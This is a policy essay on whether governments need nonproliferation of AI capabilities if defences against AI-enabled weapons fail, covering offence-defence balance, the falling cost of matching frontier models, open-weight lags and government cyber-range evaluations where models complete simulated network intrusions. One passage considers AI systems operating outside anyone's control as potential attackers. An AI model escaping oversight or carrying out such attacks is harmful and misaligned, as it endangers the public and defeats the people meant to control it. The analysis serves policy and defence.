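# Policy Options if Defences Against AI-Enabled Weapons Fail: Nonproliferation as AI Gets Cheaper

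## What would it mean for defensive hardening to fail?

Weapons of mass destruction are nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, plus anything else able to kill on a similar scale, though treaties differ on the exact definition. Mostly, only states have had the money, staff and patience to build them. Artificial intelligence may make them easier to build. A model that can help a vaccine researcher or a security engineer may also be able to help someone who intends harm, which makes it a dual-use technology, one with both peaceful and hostile uses.

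Governments have a few broad ways to respond to AI-enabled weapons. Defensive hardening makes society harder to attack. Nonproliferation stops a weapon, or the means to make it, from spreading to more actors. Counterproliferation is coercive action, such as interdiction, sabotage or a military strike, against an actor already acquiring a weapon. Hardening is the usual first choice, partly because nobody has to give anything up. Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* sketches what it might include. Operators of power grids and water systems would rework their security against hacking, and developers would build the newest AI into defensive software before attackers had anything equivalent. Governments would guard against disease by stockpiling protective equipment, watching for outbreaks, funding broad-spectrum vaccines and antivirals, and screening orders for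 synthetic DNA. Toner does not claim expertise in either field and offers the list only as an illustration.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) shows more exactly where hardening acts in a chain of five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, a first harm follows, and then the wider impact. Nonproliferation works on the first two steps. Adaptation, the paper's broader term that includes hardening, takes those two as given and works on the rest, by making dangerous use harder or costlier, blocking the first harm, or limiting the damage afterwards. In the paper's example of a criminal who uses AI to write deceptive emails, staff training blocks the theft of a document, and false papers planted on the server make the theft worth less. Nonproliferation and adaptation can overlap. DNA screening is on Toner's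 list of defences, but it is also a supply-side control, a restriction on the materials, equipment or knowledge that a weapon needs.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Training a model produces a huge set of numbers, called its parameters or weights, and anyone with those numbers and enough hardware can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the total used in training measures the training's scale. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model to pass 10^25 FLOP, while AlphaFold, a specialised model that predicts protein structure, took about 10^20, a hundred-thousandth as much. Small models can therefore matter too, although Pilz, Heim and Brown expect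 most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general models.

### Knowledge barriers and material barriers

Building any weapon requires both knowledge and physical things. AI can provide knowledge and, increasingly, the skilled labour that goes with it, but it does much less to overcome a shortage of physical materials such as uranium.

Materials, more than knowledge, limit who can build nuclear weapons. *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a year-long study based on surveys, interviews and a workshop with weapons experts, points out that a group with perfect instructions would still need fissile material, large plants and supply chains that governments regulate heavily. AI might make an existing nuclear programme more efficient, but that would not by itself enable a newcomer to build a weapon. The need for these materials and facilities made nuclear nonproliferation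 at least somewhat enforceable, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, but enforcement still took a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

The main barrier to making biological weapons is expertise rather than equipment, since start-ups, universities and drug companies all use the relevant equipment and services. For cyber weapons, expertise is almost the only barrier, according to the essay *AI and Cheap Weapons*. Chemical weapons fall in between. They require real training, but the most effective agents also require ingredients that governments control tightly and that have little commercial use.

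How far AI has already lowered the knowledge barrier is disputed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. Those tests did not show that the models would provide such help. Researchers can measure this directly with an uplift study, comparing how people perform a task with and without an AI model.

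Uplift in this sense means help for novices. Specialists also talk about "raising the ceiling", which means help for people who are already skilled. Bajema and Zarka think that well-resourced states stand to gain the most from AI, but they are sceptical about its effect on other actors. The experts they consulted doubted that AI changes most actors' decision to seek biological weapons, and the study concludes that there is no revolution yet. Part of the case is that public chatbots are unreliable and untrained users cannot easily check their answers. That argument will weaken first, as chatbots improve. The argument from motive is more durable, because most violent groups stick with methods they know, and guns and explosives are easier to get.

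### Aum Shinrikyo

The usual example in this debate is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that grew out of a yoga studio in the 1980s and came to believe it should hasten the apocalypse. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that by 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members and two dozen properties in Japan, and offices in three other countries. It spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and then done doctoral work in virology.

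The cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted a nuclear weapon and bought land in Australia in the hope of finding uranium, which illustrates how the need for materials can be a barrier. Its biological work got much further. Between 1990 and 1993, members released what they believed to be deadly agents around Tokyo, including near the parliament and the Imperial Palace, but as far as anyone can tell, nobody fell ill. On 20 March 1995, however, the cult released sarin, a chemical nerve agent, in the Tokyo underground, killing thirteen people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

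*AI and Cheap Weapons* makes the strong claim that ignorance stopped Aum. The cult had the money and the will, and with technical help its weapons would have been "many orders of magnitude more lethal". The interviews with former cult leaders that Danzig, Sageman and colleagues carried out for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011) provide decent support for some of this. Presenting the study, Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said of biology that "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", whereas a trained person making chemical weapons follows a recipe, as CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) records. This hands-on feel is tacit knowledge, which people pick up by practice and struggle to write down, so an AI model that answers questions well does not necessarily convey it.

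Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, is more cautious. He attributes the failure as much to bungling as to the inherent difficulty of the task. He also calls it over-determined, because the cult would have faced several other obstacles even if it had overcome the one that probably stopped it. The cult tested an early product on mice, saw no effect, and released it anyway. A lack of knowledge alone does not easily explain that decision, and better information would not obviously have helped the cult.

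Over-determination is less reassuring if AI can help an attacker with every obstacle. If an attacker has a one-in-five chance of clearing each of five successive obstacles (the numbers are invented), the chance of clearing them all is 0.2^5, or about 1 in 3,000. Raising the chance to four in five at one obstacle increases the total only to about 1 in 800, but raising it at all five increases the total to about 1 in 3. An assistant that helps competently from start to finish therefore adds far more risk than one that helps with a single stage. Aum supports the modest claim that lack of skill was a large part of what kept a rich and determined group from mass killing with biology. It is one very odd case, so it cannot settle how much of the gap AI would close.

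### Late defences and losing defences

Hardening can fail because it comes too late, or because it never wins. The difference decides which policies are worth having.

The first way defensive hardening can fail is by coming too late. Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. This buffer exists because the cost of matching any given capability keeps falling. Hardening is late when defenders, once they see what is coming, need longer than the buffer to get protection in place. Suppose a hacking capability spreads two years after it first appears, and utilities need five years to replace the vulnerable equipment. Attackers then have three years to exploit it. A policy that delays the capability's spread by three years would close that gap, provided the utilities use the time. Better forecasting can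 also narrow the gap, because defenders who see the danger sooner can start sooner.

Some theory supports the idea that a bad period can be temporary. In strategic studies, the offence-defence balance compares what each side must invest to win. Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* examines how that balance changes as both sides invest more. In its simple models of invasions and cyberattacks, growth in investment favours attackers when investment is low and defenders once it is high enough. War on the Rocks published a version of this argument about software, which a toy calculation can illustrate. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws, and attacker and defender each find any given flaw with probability p, independently. The attacker can exploit only the flaws the defender missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is 100 × p × (1 − p). That is 9 if both sides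 search poorly (p = 0.1), 25 if AI improves both to p = 0.5, and about 1 at p = 0.99. The number of usable flaws rises before it falls, and the policy problem is to get through the period when it is high.

The calculation overstates how well the defender does, because it counts a flaw as fixed once it is found. Old systems that a city depends on but nobody patches stay exposed however good the search for flaws becomes, though replacing them is a finite task.

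In the other kind of failure, the technology is offence-dominant, meaning that attack stays cheaper than defence even after defenders have adapted. Pilz, Heim and Brown give a biological example in which a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one. The example matters because people are often reassured that defenders will always have the better model. That lead may be worth a great deal in cybersecurity, but it is worth much less if the defender's problem is harder than the attacker's, or if both sides have reached a level beyond which a better model adds little.

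Under offence dominance there is no finite D. Delaying the capability by three years delays the attacks by three years, but society is still unable to stop them cheaply when they come. The delay benefits the people who live through those years, and somebody might invent a defence in the meantime, but a government cannot schedule an invention that nobody can yet describe. It therefore needs lasting restraint, which means keeping the capability, or some other ingredient of the weapon, out of dangerous hands for as long as attack is cheaper than defence. This is much harder than a temporary delay because the dangerous level of ability stays fixed while the cost of reaching it falls, so the restraint has to cover more people every year.

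Toner accepts that her preferred strategy could fail. The buffer may be too short or the adaptations too hard to carry out, and she would not be confident of success if several new threats arrived together. These worries are mainly about time, so the limited measures she supports to delay proliferation are a sensible response, but they would not solve the problem of a weapon that stays offence-dominant.

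The idea that some weapons are inherently offence-dominant can be challenged. *You Don't Understand the Offense Defense Balance Pt 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that technologies have no intrinsic balance. It holds that the balance depends mostly on strategy and geopolitics, and that a defensive system such as an anti-ballistic missile can destabilise relations between states. The essay makes a partial exception for biotechnology. The objection is right to the extent that "offence-dominant" describes a weapon used against a particular target by a particular kind of enemy, so a weapon's classification can change, but it applies less to enemies that take no part in geopolitics.

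### Who the attackers might be

Strategists distinguish deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation, from deterrence by denial, which makes an attack unlikely to work. Punishment works best on states, because they have territory, a population and leaders who generally want to stay in power, and because victims can locate them. The political scientist James Fearon, in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), contends that even very advanced AI will not overturn mutual nuclear vulnerability, the condition in which rivals hold back because each can destroy the other. He worries instead that AI could put weapons of mass destruction within reach of many more actors.

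Groups are harder to threaten. Aum's leaders expected the world to end and their own members to survive, and they grew bolder when their early crimes went unpunished. Repeated failures with biological weapons did change their behavior. The cult turned to chemical weapons, and its leader decided that American warnings about bioterrorism must have been a trick to waste the time of groups like his. These failures amounted to accidental deterrence by denial, but they redirected the cult without stopping it.

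Individuals are hard to deter because there are so many of them. If 100,000 people had the means for a mass-casualty attack, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year, the chance that at least one of them would try would be nearly 10 per cent a year and over 60 per cent across a decade. Nobody knows how likely a person with the means is to try, and the real figure may be far lower. Bajema and Zarka note that people have rarely had both the will and the ability to use such weapons. Even so, one person undeterred by the threat of prison or retaliation could be enough for an attack.

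AI systems acting without authorisation are the most unusual actors on the list. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely that is. To cause a disaster, such a system would need sufficient capability, a tendency to use it harmfully, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity. It has no territory to threaten, and it is unclear what punishing it would involve, so policy has to rely on how developers build, test and confine it, and on keeping the other ingredients of a weapon out of its reach. A treaty can directly bind the governments that sign it, but it reaches cults, lone attackers and unauthorised AI systems only through what each government manages to enforce at home.

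## How quickly does a dangerous AI capability become cheap?

The most capable AI models cost more to train each year, while the cost of matching any one of them falls. Training the language model GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and its successor GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Yet within two years of GPT-3, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. Training an image-recognition system to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test collection of pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a nearly fourfold fall each year.

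### Why costs rise and fall at once

Pilz, Heim and Brown explain both trends with a model that has three inputs: investment, hardware prices and algorithms. When a developer invests a sum i, hardware prices determine how many FLOP it buys, which gives a compute budget b = h(i). The algorithms determine how well a model performs for that budget, so performance is p = a(b) = a(h(i)). Both functions improve over time. The computing power a dollar buys in AI chips has doubled about every two years, and better algorithms reach the same performance with fewer operations.

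As hardware and algorithms improve, a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). The same budget also buys a better model than it did before (the performance effect). When a new capability first becomes possible, only the largest investors can afford it. Mid-sized companies can afford it later, and eventually individuals can too, but by then the largest investors have better models.

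AI companies' investment rose about thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021. Leading developers put their efficiency savings into larger models and then add more money, because more compute keeps producing better models and, in some markets, a small lead over rivals is very valuable. Bengio and colleagues estimate that compute for the largest training runs has grown about 5x a year, and that the biggest now probably exceed 10^26 FLOP. Compute is growing much faster than hardware is getting cheaper, so the cost of training a frontier model is rising.

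Leaders can lose their advantage if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and improvements since then have hardly mattered. Near a ceiling, the performance effect no longer helps the leader much, but the access effect continues and everyone else catches up. The same may be true of some weapons, if a model that gives adequate help is almost as useful to an attacker as a perfect one.

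Large investors may also fail to notice dangerous capabilities in the models they build. Pilz, Heim and Brown warn that some of these capabilities may become apparent only after a model is widely available, in which case society gets no head start.

### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

A policy with a frontier target covers whichever models are the most capable at the time. One example is a rule that leading developers must test every new flagship model. Other policies have a fixed-capability target, which means they are meant to deny access to a set level of ability even as the frontier advances. Keeping private groups from any model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon is a target of this kind.

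Rising costs make a frontier target easier to enforce, because few companies can afford to compete, but they don't help enforce a fixed-capability target. Suppose the compute used in the largest training runs grows 5x a year and the compute needed to match today's best model falls by a factor of six each year. In two years, the largest run will use 25 times as much compute as today's largest, and matching today's best model will take 1/36 as much as it does now. The leader will then be using 900 times as much compute as someone who only matches today's best model. A regulator who watches only the largest runs would miss that person, which is why *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that compute thresholds would have to come down over time.

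Weapons nonproliferation policy mostly has to target a fixed level of AI capability, because the level that is dangerous does not rise as frontier models improve. Better defences could raise it, but a government cannot rely on them if hardening has failed.

### Estimates of the rate

Catch-up algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to match an existing capability. If the requirement falls threefold each year, a model that takes nine units of compute to train today will take three in a year and one in two years. Catching up may well be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers know that the capability is possible, often know roughly how the leader achieved it, and can train on text generated by the leader's model.

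For some time the standard figure was about 3x a year, from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues that fitted a statistical model to data from 2012 to 2023. The paper considered only pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and work through problems, has since become much more important. The figure was also never very precise. Using updated data, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, lists its 95 per cent confidence interval as 1.5x to 64x.

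A later estimate of about 6x comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. A benchmark is a standard test of AI ability, and most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, which makes it hard to compare old models with new ones. The researchers combined 1,324 results, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability score for each model. They then assumed that

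C = k log F + b

where C is the capability score, F is training compute, k is the amount that extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared models of different sizes from the same family, because these share a training method. This gave k = 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for any given score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

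The estimate of k is weak because only three model families had enough data, all from Meta's Llama series and with four models each. Separately, they imply 5x, 4x and 20x, and the full range of uncertainty runs from 1x (no progress) to 50x. Ho and colleagues also excluded distilled models, which are trained on a larger model's outputs. That is reasonable for measuring algorithmic progress, but it leaves out one of the main ways that followers catch up.

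The highest of the well-known estimates comes from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. For MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), he took models from 2023 to 2025 and, at each of a series of capability levels, fitted a line through those that had reached it with the least compute so far. The median fall in required compute across the levels was 16x a year, and an average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted more was about 60x. His forecast for the following year was about 20x, with an 80 per cent confidence interval from 2x to 200x.

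As a check, Scher compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen family released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one was more capable and used roughly a tenth of the compute, which is equivalent to a reduction of about 40x a year.

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked with Ho and colleagues on the 6x estimate, was not convinced. He pointed out that xAI's Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model had a reputation for using huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient training, so almost any later model looks efficient by comparison. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from 57x to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. Shah accepted that the two models were not driving the result, although he thought the average had changed a lot for dropping so little data.

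Shah also objected to how widely the estimates vary. The same method gives anything from about 1x to more than 19,000x a year, depending on the capability level and which models are counted. Scher replied that he did not trust any single figure either, but that most were well above the 3x he had previously believed.

Some of Shah's other objections are harder to answer. Developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data, so newer models can look more capable than they are. Scher agreed that these were real limitations. Newer models also tend to reason at length before they answer, which shifts part of the cost from training to use. Scher thought this mattered little for catastrophic misuse, because an attacker mainly cares whether a model can do the task at all. Shah replied that running costs are large enough to matter on the hardest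 tasks models can currently do.

Scher's and Shah's forecasts ended up surprisingly close. The Chinese company DeepSeek used an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train an open-weight model that it released in September 2025. Scher forecast that within a year someone would match its score with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentyfold reduction. Shah forecast about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thirteenfold reduction. He expected true catch-up progress to be somewhat slower than this one target would suggest, but agreed that 3x is too low.

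### Why the estimates are fragile

These estimates rest on little data, according to an essay in Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter whose author contributed to some of them. Companies often keep the training compute of their best models secret, so researchers have few data points, and chance differences in release dates can outweigh the trend. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models alone implies that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year.

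More elaborate statistical methods avoid results like that but depend on assumptions that may be false. One model assumed that every company has equally good software at any given moment. Parker Whitfill argued that correcting this could lower the estimated rate by as much as a factor of nine. None of the estimates fully captures post-training. The essay's author guesses 10x a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2x to 50x, but says the guess might change from one day to the next.

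It is also unclear whether small developers benefit as much as large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs get bigger. The first was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which today's language models use. The second was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. In the paper's experiments, the transformer needed about 6 times less compute than the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000 times for all the improvements combined, but the largest experiments used only 10^18 FLOP, which is 100,000 times less.

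If gains do depend on scale, a capability that first needed an enormous training run may get cheaper quickly at first, then more slowly once the required run is small. A single yearly rate would then exaggerate how soon a hobbyist could train a dangerous model. However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that researchers facing a long-term compute shortage might develop algorithms that make much better use of small runs, as university labs already do to some extent. Restrictions on compute could therefore encourage research that makes those restrictions less effective.

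3x looks too slow for catch-up today, since it leaves out post-training and distillation. The 60x figure is probably too high, because of the benchmark problems that Scher himself acknowledged. About 10x to 20x is a fair central guess, but a government would be unwise to plan for only one number.

### From $100 million to $1 million

Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model that costs $100 million to train. If the cost of matching that model falls by a factor of r each year, it will reach $1 million after log 100 / log r years.

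| Yearly fall in training compute | Where the rate comes from | Years until $1 million | Years if hardware also gets cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' 2024 paper | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| 6x | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 20x | MIRI, the author's expectation | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 60x | MIRI, weighted average | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The last column assumes that the compute a dollar buys continues to double every two years. Although the highest rate is twenty times the lowest, the longest wait is only about four times the shortest, so the disagreement over rates matters less for policy than it first appears. Even at 2x a year, the bottom of Scher's range, the cost would reach $1 million in under seven years. If that rate held, it would fall to $10,000 after the same amount of time again.

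The $1 million pays only for the computing in one successful run. A newcomer would also need good training data, which can be expensive or held by a single company, and engineers who know how to keep a large cluster of chips working together. The team would also have to pay for failed runs and for experiments before the main run. These costs push the date back, probably by more for a small, secretive group than for a company that already has staff. Followers save some money because the leader has already found which broad approach works.

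Running a trained model, known as inference, also costs money. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this cost for simulated cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. A single long attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The same attempt cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight Chinese models. These costs would not stop many attackers, although a project that needed thousands of attempts would cost far more.

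### Getting a capability without a full training run

Most people who want a capability will never train a frontier-sized model, even if training one costs only $1 million. They can wait for someone to publish one. After an open release, everyone else pays only for a download and the hardware to run it. AISI stresses that an open release is permanent. Users can remove the safeguards, copies circulate, and the developer can no longer watch for misuse or withdraw the model.

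The best open-weight models are not far behind closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag at three months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. In May 2026 it put the lag at four months for the period since January. A developer that is catching up may also need much less training compute. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, scored within two points of GPT-5 on the index, five months after GPT-5 came out. Moonshot used about an eleventh as much training compute as OpenAI, although Epoch labels its estimate of GPT-5's compute speculative.

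The lag is longer for hacking. In July 2026 AISI reported that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a model from nearly seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months, as of October 2026, for GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on Epoch's own cyber index.

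These numbers come from different tests, so they do not show that the gap is steadily widening or narrowing. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders. Its testers also made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so those models probably looked slightly weaker than they are. AISI warns against applying the result to other fields, so the lag in cyber skills does not measure the lag in biology. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and AISI could not predict whether open models would repeat them.

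Still, every current figure is under a year, shorter than any of the waits in the table. The length of the adaptation buffer may therefore depend less on how fast training costs fall than on whether a well-funded company decides to publish a comparable model. Hardware doesn't limit access for long either. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

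Theft is another way to avoid paying for training. Pilz, Heim and Brown name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. A model's weights are a computer file, so only the developer's security protects them, and they are more attractive to steal when training is expensive. Theft may spread a capability less widely than open release does. A state that stole a frontier model would have good reasons to keep it to itself, although a criminal group might sell it or post it online. Running a large model at scale also takes a lot of hardware, which limits who could use a stolen copy that way.

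Thieves can also steal training methods, which would make their own training runs cheaper. OpenAI published details of the design, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Such methods now spread mainly through leaks, independent discovery and staff who change employers. This secrecy probably slows catch-up, although nobody has measured by how much.

In distillation, a developer collects answers from a strong "teacher" model and trains a smaller "student" model to imitate them. According to the Epoch AI essay, an early student called DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities with only 3 per cent of the compute used to train its teacher. The student's developer does not need the teacher's weights, because ordinary paid access may provide enough answers. Estimates of training compute usually include only the student's share, so distillation can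 look like a dramatic improvement in algorithms even though another developer had already done much of the work by training the teacher.

A student model depends on its teacher, so distillation spreads existing abilities without advancing the frontier. It may also copy some abilities badly. British and American government testers found that Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3, was the best open-weight model so far at offensive cyber tasks but far behind the leading American models. The technology news site The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap.

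If followers catch up mostly through distillation, the companies with the best models could slow them by limiting who can collect those models' answers in bulk. This would achieve little if followers rely mainly on their own algorithms. The Epoch AI essay attributes much of the recent progress to better data, including data generated by other models. But some of the studies it reviews tried to exclude distilled models and still found that costs fell severalfold each year, so limits on distillation would probably slow the decline in costs without stopping it.

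## How would governments know that hardening is failing?

Toner argues for hardening with an analogy. If the amount of uranium a bomb needs kept falling, inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Toner thinks trying to keep a fixed level of AI ability from everyone would likewise become more invasive and less effective each year. She would rather use the adaptation buffer to prepare for the capability to spread.

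By the time Toner wrote, OpenAI had said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. She concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun.

Preparing also requires acting on warnings. Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which a society identifies a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and measures whether it worked. Carrying out a response can be very slow. For example, decades passed between general knowledge of the harm from smoking and serious measures to reduce it. The paper's examples for cyberattacks include backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting an electricity grid, which limit the damage after an attack succeeds. If a hospital keeps running after a breach, the breach doesn't show that hardening has failed.

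Defenders may also have better AI than attackers, as long as the newest models stay private. Toner thinks this lead will help to some extent in some cases, and treats it as one part of using the buffer well. But *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that organisations have to invest in defence to benefit. A water company with no security staff, for example, would gain little because it wouldn't run these models.

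### Comparing the buffer with the time defenders need

Let D be the time defenders need to put adequate protection in place, B the length of the buffer, and W the length of any useful warning before the capability first appears. Hardening arrives in time if D is no greater than B + W. For an offence-dominant technology, no amount of time is enough, so D is infinite.

It is difficult to judge whether protection is "adequate", because attackers can choose their targets. If a programme protects 90 per cent of hospitals, attackers may turn to the other 10 per cent. B can also shrink without notice. Toner worries that somebody might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

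For hacking, B is currently about four to seven months, based on the lag between closed and open-weight models. D depends on what needs fixing. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took a median of 32 days to fix flaws in internet-facing equipment such as VPN devices, and fully fixed only about 54 per cent of them during the year. Competent organisations can therefore install ordinary patches within the buffer, though many do not.

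Replacing old systems is much slower. The British government's 2022 cyber security strategy gave the public sector until 2030 to become resilient to known methods of attack. If D is those eight years, defenders would be more than five years late even with a generous two years of warning. That is a bureaucratic pace, and a frightened government could move faster. It could also disconnect a vulnerable system from the internet, which is quick but may cut off a service people rely on. D therefore depends partly on how much disruption a government will accept.

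In biology, AI capability can spread before defences are ready, and an outbreak can then spread before there is a vaccine. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and Britain gave the first vaccine dose outside a trial about eleven months later, on 8 December. That was very fast by historical standards, yet the World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, wants to have a vaccine ready for initial authorisation within 100 days of recognising a new threat.

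Even a vaccine developed in 100 days could come too late. Suppose an outbreak starts with 100 infections and doubles every week with nothing to slow it (a deliberately bad case). After 100 days, about 2 million people would have caught the disease, and manufacturers would still have to make and distribute the doses. If protective equipment and distancing stretched the doubling time to three weeks, the total would be about 2,700. If infections double weekly, detecting the outbreak at 100 infections instead of 10,000 also gains about 46 days. A government that measured its biological defences only by the speed of its vaccine programme would miss most of what determines whether the vaccine arrives in time.

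### Telling late defences from losing ones

If D exceeds B + W, defences are late, but the comparison does not show whether they would ever catch up. That depends on the offence-defence balance. Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* expresses this balance, for the conquest of territory, as a ratio of the attacker's costs to the defender's.

Garfinkel and Dafoe use an invasion to illustrate how this ratio can change as both sides spend more. In their model, a front has ten possible points of attack, and each side can fit at most one unit of troops at each point. The attacker needs twice the defender's strength to break through at any point. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker concentrates its own. With one unit each, the attacker gets 0.8 units through the line. With two each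 it gets 1.2 through, with four each 0.8, and with five each none. Adding troops to both sides helps the attacker at first, while the line still has gaps, but eventually the defender has enough troops to close them. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that France's Maginot Line, which left the Belgian border uncovered partly because of cost, might have fared better if France and Germany had both spent twice as much.

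In their general model, the defender wins at high enough levels of investment if three conditions hold: full protection at any one point stops nearly all attacks there, the defender can afford full protection at every point, and blocking every individual route blocks the attack as a whole. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a defender might still win if one of them fails.

Software has a decent chance of meeting these conditions, because a program contains a finite number of flaws and a patch closes each one, provided that defenders find them faster than programmers add new ones. AI may also help defenders, because attackers and defenders who use similar tools will tend to find the same flaws. Missile defence probably doesn't meet the conditions. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, but no government can stockpile a separate vaccine against every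 agent that someone might design. Masks, clean indoor air and outbreak detection work against many agents at once, so biological attacks could look manageable with these measures even if offence looks dominant against vaccines. Bengio and colleagues cite one study suggesting that offence currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

A government needs to know whether attack or defence is ahead to decide whether it needs a few years' delay or permanent restraint. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that asking which side is ahead is very useful, since the aim is to push the balance towards defence either way. That is fair advice for someone funding security tools, who doesn't have to choose between delay and permanent restraint.

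Governments could best tell by tracking attacks on the most heavily defended targets. If defences work but are arriving late, attacks will mostly succeed against organisations that have not yet adopted them, and those that have will be fairly safe. If the technology favours attackers, the best-defended targets will keep being breached even after they have had time to learn from earlier attacks, and each extra pound spent on defence will add less than a pound to the attacker's costs. The average success rate across all targets would not distinguish these two cases.

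### What the hacking tests found

A cyber range is a simulated computer network for testing attacks safely. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, while the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

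AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. The range simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with stronger controls and no planted way in. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, as Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

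Two did. The results that AISI announced on 1 December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), were not close:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

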